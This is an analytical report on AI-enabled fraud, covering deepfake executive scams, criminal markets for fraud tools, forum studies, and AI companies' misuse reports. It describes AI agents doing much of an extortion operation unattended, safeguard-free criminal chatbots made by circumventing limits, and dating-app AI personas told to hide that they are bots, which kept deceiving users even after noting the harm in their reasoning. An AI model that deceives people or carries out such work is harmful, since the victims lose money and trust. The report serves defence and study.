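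In June 2020, an employee of an unnamed technology company received a voicemail in the chief executive's voice, asking for help with an "urgent business deal". Nisos, an American security company, analysed the recording and found it was synthetic, according to The Star's *Scammers now using deepfake audio to impersonate CEOs in fraud attempts* (2020). Investigators can rarely analyse a live call this way, because nobody has recorded it.

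The largest set of such cases is now before a court in New York. The US Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) announced charges against Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit on 5 November. The department uses "super intelligence" for AI because of an order from President Trump, according to Information Age's *CEO deepfakes used to steal $190 million* (2026). The alleged total is US$129 million; the Information Age headline gives it in Australian dollars. Police arrested the men in Spain and Britain, and the United States has asked for their extradition, but no court has tested the allegations.

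Prosecutors say the group imitated chief executives' voices, and sometimes their faces, in calls to employees who could approve large payments. The fake executive passed the employee on to a fake lawyer, who eventually supplied the account details. Some of the money went to accounts in Singapore and China. The method closely resembles the one used on the finance director in Singapore, but that doesn't mean the same people carried out both frauds.

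One of the group's alleged attempts failed. On 8 October 2024, an employee of a New York investment bank received an email that seemed to come from the chief executive, with a non-disclosure agreement attached and the name of an outside lawyer to call. The employee authorised a payment of about $2.85 million, but the bank's back office stopped it. *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money*, Brinsa's commentary on the indictment, notes that prosecutors don't explain why the back office stepped in. It may have noticed something odd about the account, or called someone. A month later, a bank in Rhode Island lost about $2.68 million to the same method.

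### How common it is and whether it pays

These cases establish that criminals use deepfakes of executives to obtain payments, and they show fairly well how. The Arup case also provides some evidence that the deepfake made a difference. The employee distrusted the first email but paid after a video meeting, so the meeting may well have settled their doubts, though nobody can know whether more emails would have done the same.

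These cases are very little help in estimating how often fraudsters clone executives' voices, because police and journalists pick out unusual cases, such as a fake chief executive on Zoom. The police would probably not have given a day-by-day account of a company losing $499,000 to an ordinary fake invoice. Around the time Singapore police warned about the fake prime minister, two business email compromise (BEC) cases targeting local companies for more than $40 million came to light, according to Fintech News Singapore. The fake prime minister scam brought in less than a tenth of that amount.

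The FBI's complaint data, for all their gaps, are a better guide to frequency. About one BEC complaint in 190 mentioned AI in 2025.

The cases also don't show whether cloning an executive is more profitable than using email alone. The Timor-Leste email fraud took two-thirds more than the fake meeting at Arup, at least until the authorities froze the money. But these are the biggest successes of each method, and they don't show what a typical attempt earns. A proper comparison needs the number of companies that criminals approached with each method, the money they kept and what the attempts cost them.

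The American indictment is more useful than most sources because it gives a rough number of attempts. Prosecutors allege that the group targeted thousands of companies and took $129 million. If "thousands" means 2,000 to 10,000, the average was about $13,000 to $65,000 per company approached, before the costs of callers and money laundering. There is no matching figure for a similar group that used only email, so this average doesn't show what the AI added.

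### Checks that survive a familiar voice

Many companies tell employees to confirm an unusual emailed request by speaking to the person who sent it. The employee has to reach that person through a channel the fraudster doesn't control, and has to recognise the voice. Before voice cloning, recognising the voice often made up for using the wrong channel, because an employee who carelessly rang the number in a fake email would hear a stranger. The fraudster may now answer that call with a clone of the boss's voice.

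The fraudster can also call first. An employee who thinks they have just spoken to the chief executive by phone or seen them on Zoom will probably feel that the check is complete. The name or number on the screen doesn't prove who is calling, because criminals can fake caller ID. A payment procedure shouldn't depend on whether people can tell a real voice from a cloned one.

The employee hangs up and **calls a known number** from the company directory or an old contract, never one from the message or the call. Scamwatch, the Australian government's anti-scam service, recommends calling back through contact details one already trusts, according to eWeek's *AI Voice-Cloning Scams Put Australian Households and Businesses on Alert*. Replying in the same WhatsApp chat is not enough, because the account may be genuine but stolen, as the Hong Kong father's was. Requests from outside lawyers need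 the same check. The group in the American case generally used the names of real lawyers at large firms, so looking up the name online would have falsely reassured the employee. Calling the firm's switchboard would have worked much better.

**A second approver** protects the company only if that person checks something independently. In the Arup case, according to The Standard, the fraudsters had told other employees to attend the meeting too, and a colleague who had watched the same recording would have been a poor safeguard. Brinsa suggests that someone who wasn't on the call should confirm the receiving account, using information the callers didn't supply. The New York bank is the best example of a second check working, though nobody outside the bank knows what its back office noticed.

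A company or its bank can hold the first payment to any new account for a day or two. The timing in three of the cases suggests how much this delay would have helped.

| Case | First contact to payment | Payment to discovery | Amount sent | Frozen or recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arup, January 2024 | 15 payments within about a week | Less than a week | $25.6 million | None in the official account |
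| Commodity firm, July 2024 | 4 days | 4 days at most | $42.3 million | $41.3 million |
| Finance director, March 2025 | 2 days | 1 day | $499,000 | Nearly all |

A two-day hold would have kept the finance director's money in the bank until after the second demand made him suspicious, though the scammers might have waited for the first payment to arrive before making that demand. The commodity firm took four days to pay even without a hold, and nobody called the supplier in that time. A delay therefore needs to include a check, such as a call to the payee or to the executive who supposedly gave the order.

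Hong Kong police also suggest testing the person on the screen, for example by asking them to turn their head or answer a question only the real person could answer. Either test would have exposed the recordings used in Hong Kong. The head movement is less reliable against software that changes a face live. Few junior employees will be comfortable asking a chief financial officer to do it, but they are more likely to ask if the company requires it of everyone.

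Secrecy is harder to deal with, because some real deals are confidential. Prosecutors say Soall kept a handwritten script for his calls as the lawyer. If an employee asked whether anyone else had signed a non-disclosure agreement, he was to reply that the chief executive had expected the question and that the answer was "not yet". After that, even talking to a colleague could feel like disobedience. A company can remove much of this pressure by telling staff in advance that no confidentiality agreement stops them from talking to the people who check payments, and that nobody will get into trouble for delaying a payment, even if the caller is the real chief executive.

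## Studies of the markets that sell fraud tools

The group charged in New York allegedly had callers, a written script and a way to launder the money. Interpol claims more broadly that criminals no longer need to build such an operation themselves. In its assessment, Interpol writes that generative AI "has lowered the barriers for entry into fraud". Eight pages later, it attributes the change to AI, cryptocurrencies and fraud-as-a-service together. If ready-made kits were the main cause, fraud would have become easier even without AI.

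The claim has three parts: fraud tools are for sale, unskilled people buy them, and those buyers make money. People who study criminal markets can see advertisements and prices, and sometimes payments. They rarely learn how skilled a buyer is, and almost never learn whether the buyer's fraud worked.

Interpol's profile of offenders doesn't quite fit the claim. Interpol describes fraudsters as highly organised, skilled and adaptable, but rates their access to money and equipment as only moderate, which it takes as a likely sign of low start-up costs. Fraud may be cheap to start but hard to do well. However, the profile draws on data from police forces, which tend to bring Interpol their larger cases, so it is probably a poor guide to beginners.

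### How the trade works

Few fraudsters make everything they use. Some sellers offer phishing kits or lists of telephone numbers. Others build fake trading sites that show victims invented profits, or rent out face-swapping or voice software. Interpol describes criminal groups in Eastern Europe selling phishing kits to scam centres in Southeast Asia, which then use networks in South Asia to launder the proceeds.

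Buyers in this trade can't complain to the police if a seller takes their money and disappears, so guarantee services exist to protect them. Huione Guarantee and its rival Xinbi Guarantee, both Chinese-language marketplaces on Telegram, held a buyer's payment in escrow until the seller delivered. Sellers also left a deposit, which the marketplace could use to compensate cheated customers. This protection allowed scam centres to buy from strangers and specialists to make a living from one small part of a fraud.

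Criminals were running tools for paying customers before generative AI. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), by the British cybercrime researchers Hughes, Collier and Thomas, traces the practice to the 2000s. Criminals who sold hard-to-use tools found that customers needed a lot of help with them, and it became more profitable to run the tools for the customers and charge for the service. By the time ChatGPT appeared, a beginner could already rent much of what a fraud required.

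Some frauds need even less technology. Interpol describes trafficking networks in West and Central Africa that run pyramid schemes with what it calls low-tech tools, such as messaging apps, mobile money and in-person recruitment. The schemes work because victims trust the relatives who recruit them.

### Lighthouse and the share that is AI

Lighthouse, the phishing kit vendor whose customers paid about $200 at a time, shows how large such a service can grow. Google sued its operators in November 2025, alleging that criminals had used the kit to create about 200,000 fake websites in 20 days, with victims in at least 121 countries.

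Very little of this requires AI. The kit mainly copies web pages, which ordinary software could already do before 2022. Its templates imitate the look of a bank, a postal service or a toll road operator. Software can put the same template on thousands of web addresses, and a form on each page sends whatever the victim types to the criminal. A language model could help by translating the text messages that lure people to the page, or by varying their wording to get past spam filters.

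Group-IB's *Weaponized AI* (2026) describes a smaller service run by GXC Team, a Spanish-speaking group. It sold phishing kits for $150 to $900 that imitated more than 36 Spanish banks, government agencies and other organisations. For $500 a month, customers also got a malicious Android app that intercepted the one-time codes banks send by text message. Group-IB praises the group's "innovative use of AI-powered phishing" but says its tools weren't technically advanced. The app probably mattered more to customers than any AI, because a stolen password is often useless without the code.

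So a rise in fraud-as-a-service isn't by itself evidence about AI. The trade could make fraud much easier even if AI contributed little, such as better spelling.

### What is on sale

*Weaponized AI* is the full report behind the press release that Interpol cited for the ten-second voice clone and the "synthetic identity kits". Group-IB's analysts searched criminal forums and Telegram channels for keywords, recorded prices and drew on the company's investigations. They call the prices representative but don't say how many advertisements each price range is based on.

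| Product | Advertised price |
|---|---|
| Fake identity set (photos, documents) | $5–15 |
| Ready-made deepfake photo or video | $10–50 |
| Chatbot without safeguards | $30–200 a month |
| Software for sending malicious spam | $50–1,000 |
| Voice software for fraudulent calls | $1,000–3,000 |
| Live face-swapping software | $1,000–10,000 |

In the price table of Group-IB's report, the product sold for $5 to $15 is a set of photos and documents. Voice software is a separate item that costs at least 200 times as much. Yet Interpol wrote that the kits come "complete with" video avatars, voice clones and biometric data, at affordable prices. Group-IB makes a similar claim in its press release and the main text of its report, with $5 as the lowest price. Most likely, Group-IB described everything on the market as one product and gave the price of the cheapest item.

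The full report doesn't give a source for the ten-second figure either. Group-IB doesn't describe a test, name the software or say who found the clone convincing. It mentions an experiment with the broadcaster Channel News Asia that cloned a journalist's voice on a public platform, but doesn't say there how much audio that took. The figure may well be right, but neither Interpol nor anyone else can check it.

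The experiment also shows that a criminal can get a cloned voice without using a criminal market. Group-IB writes that off-the-shelf voice services cost less than $10 a month and that public platforms offer high quality at consumer prices. The $1,000 products add things a call centre needs, such as a telephone system and scripts. An ordinary subscription may be enough to imitate one voice once. Counting criminal sellers therefore misses some of the easiest ways to get the technology.

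Group-IB counted them anyway, along with forum discussions whose titles contained AI keywords:

| Year | New discussions with AI keywords in the title | Usernames posting about deepfake services |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 4,592 | 7 |
| 2023 | 24,084 | 15 |
| 2024 | 26,134 | 50 |
| 2025 | 23,621 | 53 by September; 76 estimated for the year |

Group-IB's headline figure is a 371 per cent rise in such discussions between 2019 and 2025. Almost all of that rise came in 2023, the first full year of ChatGPT, when AI was also being widely discussed outside these markets. The number then stayed roughly level, and in 2025 it was 10 per cent lower than in 2024.

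The deepfake count is more informative, because it kept rising after the excitement had passed. But it is small, and the 2025 estimate of 76 usernames is probably a bit high. It looks like the September count scaled up in proportion to the months left, which would work for posts but overstates the number of different usernames, because a seller who posts in both March and November counts only once. The search also required the term "KYC" ("know your customer"), which refers to the identity checks that banks run on new clients. The count therefore mostly reflects interest in fooling a bank's software and captures little of the interest in deepfakes meant to fool a person.

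The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime found a steeper rise in Southeast Asia, reporting in October 2024 that mentions of deepfakes on the criminal platforms it monitored had grown by more than 600 per cent that year. A mention can be an advertisement, a question or a link to a news story, so the increase is better evidence of interest than of sales.

Some products also aren't what their sellers claim. Rapid7 (2026), a security company, calls the market for criminal AI volatile and "heavily exposed to hype". It found that some services are useful and others are "little more than repackaged public models marketed at inflated prices". Hughes and colleagues cite an earlier study of 212 criminal chatbot services, which found that they relied on just eight underlying ones. They also quote a forum post from people who said they had built one of the best-known criminal chatbots. The posters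 complained about their press coverage and said the product was only an unrestricted ChatGPT, which anyone could match with a well-known trick.

Still, the evidence supports the first part of Interpol's claim. Tools for AI-enabled fraud are on sale, and several cost less than a restaurant meal.

### Who buys

Group-IB writes that "non-technical novices can now launch high-impact attacks at scale" for the price of a streaming subscription. It offers much less evidence about customers than about products, and some of the customer evidence counts against that claim.

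The most advanced product in the price table is live face-swapping. Group-IB says the developers it tracks sell it mostly to large scam enterprises. One seller's Telegram channel has more than 11,000 subscribers, but subscribing is free, and the subscribers presumably include police officers, journalists and Group-IB's own analysts. In a separate summary of its research, Group-IB calls live deepfakes a niche and notes that criminals are recruiting "AI video actors" for them, which is not something a novice does. The large enterprises that buy face-swapping also resemble the customers Chainalysis could see paying AI vendors, which is another reason to suspect that size explains much of those customers' higher revenue.

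A beginner would more plausibly buy a chatbot without safeguards. Group-IB knows of at least three active vendors and thinks they probably have more than 1,000 users in total, though it doesn't explain that estimate. A thousand users paying $30 to $200 a month would bring in between $360,000 and $2.4 million a year. Chainalysis counted at least $14 billion going to crypto scams alone in 2025. A cheap tool can matter far more than its price suggests, but it's hard to see how a market this small could be what Group-IB calls the "core infrastructure" of cybercrime.

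On the forums that Hughes and colleagues studied, much of the demand came from people asking for free access. This suggests that they were inexperienced, since an established gang can afford $30, and that many of them never became buyers.

Payments to Lighthouse are perhaps the best sign that small operators buy fraud tools. The thousands of small deposits appear to come from many small customers or from fewer repeat customers. Blockchain data can't show which, or how skilled the payers are. The second part of Interpol's claim is plausible for phishing kits, but the known buyers of AI tools are mostly large organisations, and beginners are largely unobserved.

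### Whether beginners succeed

Hughes and colleagues looked for evidence on this in CrimeBB, a Cambridge University collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. They selected 97,895 discussions that contained AI-related words and began between November 2022 and December 2025. Two researchers analysed 3,203 of them, and one of the two analysed more than 20,000 others. The team later added data up to July 2026.

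The researchers chose some discussions at random and used a language model to pick out others that seemed to be about writing code with AI. The model's selection was much longer and more interesting to read, but they found that on its own it would have given a "wholly misleading" picture, because it made AI coding look common when most of the discussions were about other things. Any company that searches criminal forums for discussions of AI runs the same risk of overstating how common they are.

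The researchers found little sign that AI had helped beginners into cybercrime, and no significant evidence that novices had succeeded in using criminal chatbots to learn or to build working tools. Ordinary chatbots helped people who could already program with routine code, often in their day jobs, but people who couldn't program didn't know what to ask for or how to fix the result. They did better with the ready-made scripts that have circulated on forums for years. When one user posted instructions for disguising malicious software with an AI model's help, another mocked them, saying security analysts could work an hour a day if this was the future of malware.

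This is strong evidence about hacking but weaker evidence about fraud, because most fraudsters don't need to write code. Hughes and colleagues also make this point. They say the hard parts of a criminal business are finding customers or victims, avoiding detection and getting the money out, and free code doesn't help much with any of these.

They found more successful use of AI in schemes that were already repetitive. Forum members used it to fill websites with text for advertising revenue, run fake social media accounts and keep up conversations in romance scams. One described answering messages in a cloned voice in real time, and occasionally making a deepfake video call when a target wanted proof. But this person had to work up to this, starting with simpler deepfakes and buying a computer and better software as the money came in.

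Others reported disappointing results. One forum member guessed that if 5,000 people tried to make money from an AI-generated influencer, 4,995 would fail. Romance scammers complained that lonely people were now talking to chatbots instead, and that the rest had become suspicious of anything that seemed automated. If a tool lets everybody send a hundred times as many messages, each message is worth less, because beginners and other scammers are all competing for the same victims.

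Unlike the earlier data, the 2026 data showed forum members adopting Anthropic's Claude for coding on a large scale, starting in January, as legitimate programmers did. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it. A new kind of post also became common, in which a member announced a finished AI-assisted project but couldn't find a way to make money from it. Some members who discussed their finances were topping up their fraud income with low-paid manual work. Fraudsters also sold one another fake access to Claude, the kind of fraud that guarantee services were set up to prevent.

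### AI at each stage of a fraud

In a second academic study, *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) examined at which stages of a fraud criminals discuss AI. They collected 373,024 posts and comments, dating from 2018 to January 2026, from nine communities on Dread, an English-language dark web forum. They sorted the communities into six stages of a fraud, from learning technical skills to laundering the proceeds, and searched for 32 AI-related expressions.

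Only 1,102 posts and comments (0.30 per cent) matched. The monthly rate rose about twentyfold after ChatGPT's release, from a very low base. One hacking community accounted for 62 per cent of the matches. The two communities most directly concerned with money, one about attacking banks and one about laundering, had eight matches between them.

The small size of those two communities partly explains the low number. Excluding the hacking community, the other six mentioned AI in about 0.14 per cent of their posts and comments. At that rate, the two would have had about 25 mentions, well above the eight they had. In the communities for forged documents, where one would expect discussion of synthetic identity kits, 30 of about 16,600 posts and comments mentioned AI.

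The search probably missed some discussion of AI, because the published list of search terms includes product names and phrases such as "voice cloning" but not "AI" on its own. Sundriyal and colleagues also left out communities that serve as customer support for criminal marketplaces, because they were interested in shared knowledge rather than sales. People who have found a profitable trick also have good reason not to post about it. The researchers say they can't tell whether AI is of little use in the later stages, hasn't reached them yet, or is being used by people who don't discuss it.

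Their membership data may be more informative about beginners than the AI counts are. The 8.8 per cent of accounts active in three or more stages wrote nearly half of all posts and comments. The typical account outside that group posted or commented twice, with less than a day between its first and last contribution. Some of these people surely carried on elsewhere or read without posting, but most newcomers to Dread don't seem to become regulars, with or without AI.

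### What open forums miss

The people who run large frauds probably don't discuss them on open forums. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge this, and write that their data offer little direct insight into deepfake fraud against companies and consumers, which more professional groups seem to carry out. But they argue that useful methods spread. If AI had transformed cybercrime, they would expect to see guides and tools for sale on the forums by now, as happened with earlier techniques.

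That argument is strong for coding tools but weaker for face-swapping tools. A market for those appeared on Telegram marketplaces such as Huione Guarantee, but the researchers didn't see it because the customers were scam centres in Southeast Asia, not English-speaking hobbyists. The forum evidence therefore shows that AI has done little for the inexperienced people who use forums, who are the people Interpol's claim is about, but it doesn't show that AI has done little for fraud as a whole.

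Group-IB has some data on actual use from a financial institution it helped to protect. Between January and August 2025, it identified 8,065 attempts to get past the institution's identity checks with deepfake photos to apply for loans. It also identified 88 devices. If those devices made all the attempts, they averaged about 92 each, which looks more like a few busy operations than thousands of newcomers. Group-IB doesn't say how many applicants received a loan.

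### Speed and scale

Interpol officials have described AI's role more modestly than the assessment does. Neal Jetton, Interpol's cybercrime director, said in June 2026 that AI was not necessarily creating new types of crime but "increasing the scale, scope, and efficiency" of existing ones, according to CNA's *AI supercharging online scams across Asia, warns Interpol's cybercrime chief* (2026). On 1 October, Bjørn Watne, Interpol's chief information security officer, told CNBC that AI mainly adds speed and scale to techniques criminals already use. He called this an improvement more than a revolution, according to RYT9's *อินเตอร์โพลเตือน AI ทำให้ภัยคุกคามไซเบอร์รุนแรงขึ้น*, a Thai news story about the interview.

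Neither man denied that AI makes fraud worse. Watne said that scammers can use it to target many victims at once, and that better translation and more convincing online identities make a fake approach harder to recognise. But speed and scale mainly help somebody who already has a working fraud, such as a gang with money launderers and a tested script that it can use on many more people. A beginner who has neither may just make more failed attempts.

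Language is probably the best example of AI lowering the barrier to fraud. A fraudster who writes poor English used to need a partner or a script, and can now produce fluent messages for free. This requires no technical skill or criminal marketplace, so it would hardly show up in the studies of sellers and forums. Even here, the gain may go mostly to existing gangs, and AI may be lowering the skill needed to work in a fraud operation more than the skill needed to run one. Group-IB found a call centre in June 2025 where software transcribed each conversation and suggested replies for the caller to use. This must have made inexperienced callers more useful, but they worked for somebody who had built the system and tracked their performance. Group-IB says such centres still rely on people for the critical stages.

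Evidence on the third part of Interpol's claim would have to come from sellers' records. When police shut down a service, as Spain's Guardia Civil did with GXC Team in October 2025, they may obtain a list of customers and the websites each one created. Investigators could then count how many customers had no earlier record of fraud, how many ever collected a victim's details, and how many turned those details into money. If most first-time customers paid $200, deceived nobody and gave up, the trade would be selling mainly to hopeful amateurs, though Lighthouse could have made its money whether or not its customers succeeded.

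## AI companies' misuse reports and the warning about agents

Interpol warns that AI agents can now "autonomously plan and execute entire fraud schemes", whereas somebody who buys a phishing kit still has to run the fraud themselves. Interpol's only example is the extortion case in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* of August 2025. In misuse reports like this one, AI companies describe customers they have caught using their models for crime or spying.

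Interpol's statement that agents "can" run a fraud might mean that they are capable of it, or that criminals have already used them to do it. Interpol cites no experiment on agents' capabilities, so its claim depends on the extortion case, whose steps it lists. Its press release describes the fraud as ending in "ransom demands", although people who pay a ransom know they are paying a criminal and fraud victims usually don't.

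### A break-in and a ransom note

In about a month, one criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, against at least 17 organisations, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. Anthropic writes that the operation "potentially" affected them, so it may not have confirmed a successful break-in at each one. The criminal copied private files and threatened to publish them unless the organisations paid. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, and a few were higher. Anthropic doesn't say whether anybody paid.

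Claude Code did a large part of the work. It searched for vulnerable systems, helped the criminal get into them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen records. It then studied the victims' finances to work out how much to demand, and wrote ransom notes that quoted exact sums from their accounts and set a deadline of two or three days. It drew up "profit plans" that compared ways to make money from the data, such as blackmailing the organisation, selling the files to other criminals or blackmailing the people named in them.

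The human operator decided to make money this way and wrote a file of standing instructions, with preferred methods and rules for ranking targets. Anthropic says the file was only a guide and that Claude made "both tactical and strategic decisions", including which data to take. But the plan compared several options, which suggests that someone other than Claude was going to choose between them.

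Anthropic's descriptions of Claude's independence vary. In parts of the report, Claude gives "real-time assistance" during a break-in. Jacob Klein, who heads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", according to OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*. A reconstructed sample in the report indicates that the operator had switched off confirmation requests, so Claude probably did much of the work unattended. Anthropic doesn't say how often the operator stepped in to correct or redirect it.

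The case is good evidence that an agent can do much of the work of a serious crime for one person, but it is poor evidence about fraud, because the main lie in Anthropic's account is what the operator told Claude about the purpose of the work. The stolen files included bank details and social security numbers, which criminals could later use to impersonate people, but that would be a separate crime.

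### The fraud cases in the same report

Interpol could have found actual frauds later in the same document, where Anthropic describes four services that used AI to support fraud. But no agent ran a whole scheme in any of them.

The largest was a Telegram bot for romance scammers, with more than 10,000 monthly users. It gave them access to several AI models and advertised Claude as the one with high emotional intelligence. A scammer could, for example, ask it to write a compliment for a particular target in a language the scammer didn't speak. The service's messages were mostly in Chinese, and its users' targets were in the United States, Japan and South Korea. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the users defrauded anyone.

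Another criminal used Claude to sort data stolen from people's computers into profiles of their habits and interests, which can help a fraudster choose whom to approach. A third used Claude Code to maintain a shop that sold stolen credit cards. The fourth sold synthetic identities, but the report contains almost nothing about how that service worked because Anthropic seems to have pasted the description of the card shop under its heading by mistake.

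Anthropic calls these cases "an end-to-end fraud supply chain". The phrase is fair if it means that criminals somewhere use AI at each stage, but the four services belonged to different people, who each used AI for their own part of the business. The cases don't show a single agent finding a victim, winning their trust and collecting the money.

One fraud in the report involves North Koreans who get remote jobs at technology companies by pretending to be somebody else. Their wages are meant to help fund the country's weapons programmes. Anthropic found that these workers seemed unable to do basic technical tasks or write professional messages without Claude. Building websites and apps made up 61 per cent of their activity and other programming 26 per cent, so they used AI much more to do their jobs than to get them.

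This is better evidence that AI helps unskilled people commit fraud than anything Hughes and colleagues found on criminal forums. But unlike a beginner working alone, the workers have the support of a government that can supply false identities and get the wages home.

### What an agent would add

A scammer who uses a chatbot still has to do a lot. They paste in the victim's last message, ask for a reply and copy it back into WhatsApp. They also have to remember what they told each victim, which could mean keeping track of thirty invented lives if they talk to that many people.

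An agent could store a record of each victim and read it before every message. If a victim mentioned a daughter's operation in the first week, the agent could ask about it in the third. TRM Labs already describes chat systems that keep such profiles over weeks. A scammer could run the same program for many victims at once.

Many companies' automated chat assistants can already remember earlier messages and reply. A more independent agent would also need access to accounts, so that it could find people on a dating site, contact them, and write again a few days later if they stopped replying. It would have to decide when to ask for money and how much, check whether the payment had arrived, and change the story if it hadn't.

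Collecting the money is probably the hardest part of a fraud to automate. Software needs only an address to receive cryptocurrency, but a bank account has to be in somebody's name, and the criminals need to move the money before the bank freezes it.

### AI inside the scam centres

OpenAI has published more about scam centres than Anthropic has, and mostly describes AI being used for office work. Its report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) found that criminals were fitting AI into their existing methods "rather than building new workflows around AI". One of its case studies, *Scam operations* (2025), covers networks that probably worked from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. They used ChatGPT for scripts, impersonation, translation and conversations with victims.

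According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), published in February, a network that the company named "Date Bait" very likely operated from Cambodia. It advertised a fake dating agency called Klub Romantis to young Indonesian men. The advertisements led to an automated chatbot that played a flirtatious receptionist. It asked each man what kind of woman and relationship he wanted, then sent him to Telegram.

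On Telegram, a mixture of staff and automated messages kept him interested. A scammer posing as a "mentor" then took over, using ChatGPT to write and translate messages that pressed him to complete a series of "missions". These were payments for things like a VIP card or a hotel deposit, and each cost more than the one before. The scammers called the last and largest demand the "kill", and blocked him once he had paid all he could. They also used ChatGPT to produce daily reports listing each victim, the staff assigned to them and the amount expected from the kill.

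The network automated the opening conversations, which are much alike and where losing one target matters little. People took over as the sums grew. Group-IB found that AI-assisted call centres also still relied on people at the critical stages. OpenAI called even the network's mix of an automated chatbot and staff unusual. It also thought that the targeted advertisements, which the scammers could have bought without AI, had done much to bring in victims.

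In a second operation from the same report, scammers posed as lawyers who could recover money people had already lost to fraud. They invented at least six law firms and used ChatGPT to produce fake bar association cards. Their most common request to ChatGPT was for translation.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (late July 2026) describes a network in or around Poipet, a Cambodian city known for scam compounds. The network ran romance, investment and gambling scams and impersonated police. Scammers used ChatGPT to create false identities, write and translate messages, and forge documents such as passports and legal notices. Managers used it to record workers' debts, fines and salary deductions. Some conversations mentioned detention and attempts to escape. These records suggest that the network still depended heavily on human labour, because there would be less need to hold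 people by force if an AI agent were doing the work.

Criminals also use AI after the victim has paid. Microsoft's *Cyber Signals Issue 9* (2025), as quoted by Newsbytes.PH, describes customer service chatbots on fake shopping sites that stall buyers with scripted excuses, so buyers take longer to ask their bank for a refund. This needs little planning, since the chatbot only has to sound helpful enough to keep the buyer waiting.

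### The dating apps

A network of more than 20 dating apps is the closest thing to an automated scam in these reports. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, says a company in China used Claude to build the apps and to play many of the people on them. The company advertised its service as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 AI personas talking with at least 25,000 people.

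Claude handled about 2.36 million messages in those two weeks, an average of about 94 for each of the 25,000 users and 500 for each persona. The personas had instructions to never admit they were automated and to lead each user through a fixed series of conversational stages. Other software generated fake likes and profile visits and tracked which users had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot.

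About one profile in four belonged to a real person. The company paid these people to hold video calls and follow users on social media, which made the app look genuine. Another company's AI model suggested three replies to each message, and the worker tapped one.

Users got a limited number of messages and matches, and had to buy coins in the app to get more. A user could therefore match with a persona, talk to it and pay without any human on the other side. In that limited sense, software did run a deception from first contact to payment.

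It still falls well short of Interpol's description. The company designed the stages, set the prices and hired the workers, and the app's payment system charged every user the same way. Claude only had to keep the conversation going, not plan the fraud or choose when to ask someone for their savings. The users also received something for their money, although not the human companionship they thought they were buying. Anthropic doesn't say how much they spent, so the average loss could be anything from a few dollars to thousands.

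| Operation | What AI did | What people did | How victims paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romance bot, 2025 | Wrote messages on request | Ran the scams | Not reported |
| Klub Romantis, 2026 | Advertisements, first chat, translation, daily reports | Ran later conversations and demanded money | Bank transfer, digital wallet |
| Fake lawyers, 2026 | Mostly translation, some forged documents | Posed as lawyers and demanded fees | Cryptocurrency |
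| Poipet network, 2026 | Identities, messages, translation, forged documents | Ran several kinds of scam | Deposits, fees and fake fines |
| Dating apps, 2026 | Most conversations | Designed the apps, made video calls | Coins bought in the app |

Apart from the dating apps, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI describes a scam in which AI dealt with the victim from the first message to the payment. Models may already be able to do more than the companies report. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Open-Weight Models Reached Bank-Transfer Request Stage in 21 of 190 Tests* (2026) describe simulations in which some models ran scam conversations as far as a request for money, although the targets were also software.

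### Agents are further along in break-ins

Since Interpol's assessment came out, criminals have let agents hack far more independently. Anthropic reported in September that AI carried out or coordinated the attack in most of the hacking operations it described, while people chose the targets and reviewed what the AI had stolen. One suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used agents for nearly all of the work in an operation that broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

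Two cases that made the news in autumn 2026 were also thefts. *AI Agents Used to Steal 600K+ Credit-Card Records* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that one operator used agents in more than 100 attacks and compromised 27 organisations. The agents ran on Claude and two Chinese models, DeepSeek and GLM, according to *AI agents stole 600,000 credit card records for $25 a scan* (Constantin, 2026). In November, another attacker's agents took 737,793 card numbers from three payment processors in nine days, according to *AI Agents Stole 737,793 Payment Cards From Three Payment Processors* (Faisal, 2026). About 400,000 of the cards had not expired.

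Fraudsters may use the stolen cards to commit a great deal of fraud. But the agents got the card numbers from computers and didn't have to persuade the cardholders of anything.

Break-ins came first, plausibly because an agent attacking a computer finds out within seconds whether an attempt worked, and can try thousands of other systems if it didn't. A romance-baiting victim may take weeks to decide, ask for a video call or talk to a suspicious relative, and the agent may never learn which message put the victim off. None of these obstacles looks permanent; the dating apps, for example, got around the video calls by hiring people.

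Microsoft's wording fits this record better than Interpol's. In its *Digital Defense Report*, Microsoft (2026) says AI lets attackers operate with greater speed, scale and autonomy. A summary of the report in Microsoft's *Security Insider* on 1 October says agents "are beginning to automate more of the attack chain". Seven months earlier, Interpol had written that agents could already run the whole chain, and had applied this claim to fraud.

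### What the companies can't see

Each AI company sees only what happens on its own service. On the dating apps, Claude supplied the conversation while models from other companies suggested replies and produced pictures. When a scammer pastes a message into ChatGPT for translation, OpenAI can read the message but usually can't tell whether the victim answered it. If a criminal runs a downloaded model on their own computer, its developer can't see how it is used.

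A company can also miss misuse of its own service. Anthropic says the instructions behind the dating personas looked like those of an ordinary role-playing or companion app, and that neither the deception nor the charges were visible in any conversation. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, the model's written reasoning mentioned the harm, including when users disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, but the model stayed in character.

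Well-run operations could be missing from these reports because careless criminals are easier to catch. Some of the Date Bait users, for example, asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer", which a well-run operation presumably wouldn't do.

The companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it selected the most notable and novel ones. Nobody can use them to estimate how common AI is in fraud, or how often it runs without supervision. So far, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published a case of a romance-baiting scam run entirely by an agent. The selection makes that absence a little more informative, because a company looking for novel cases would have good reason to publish one.

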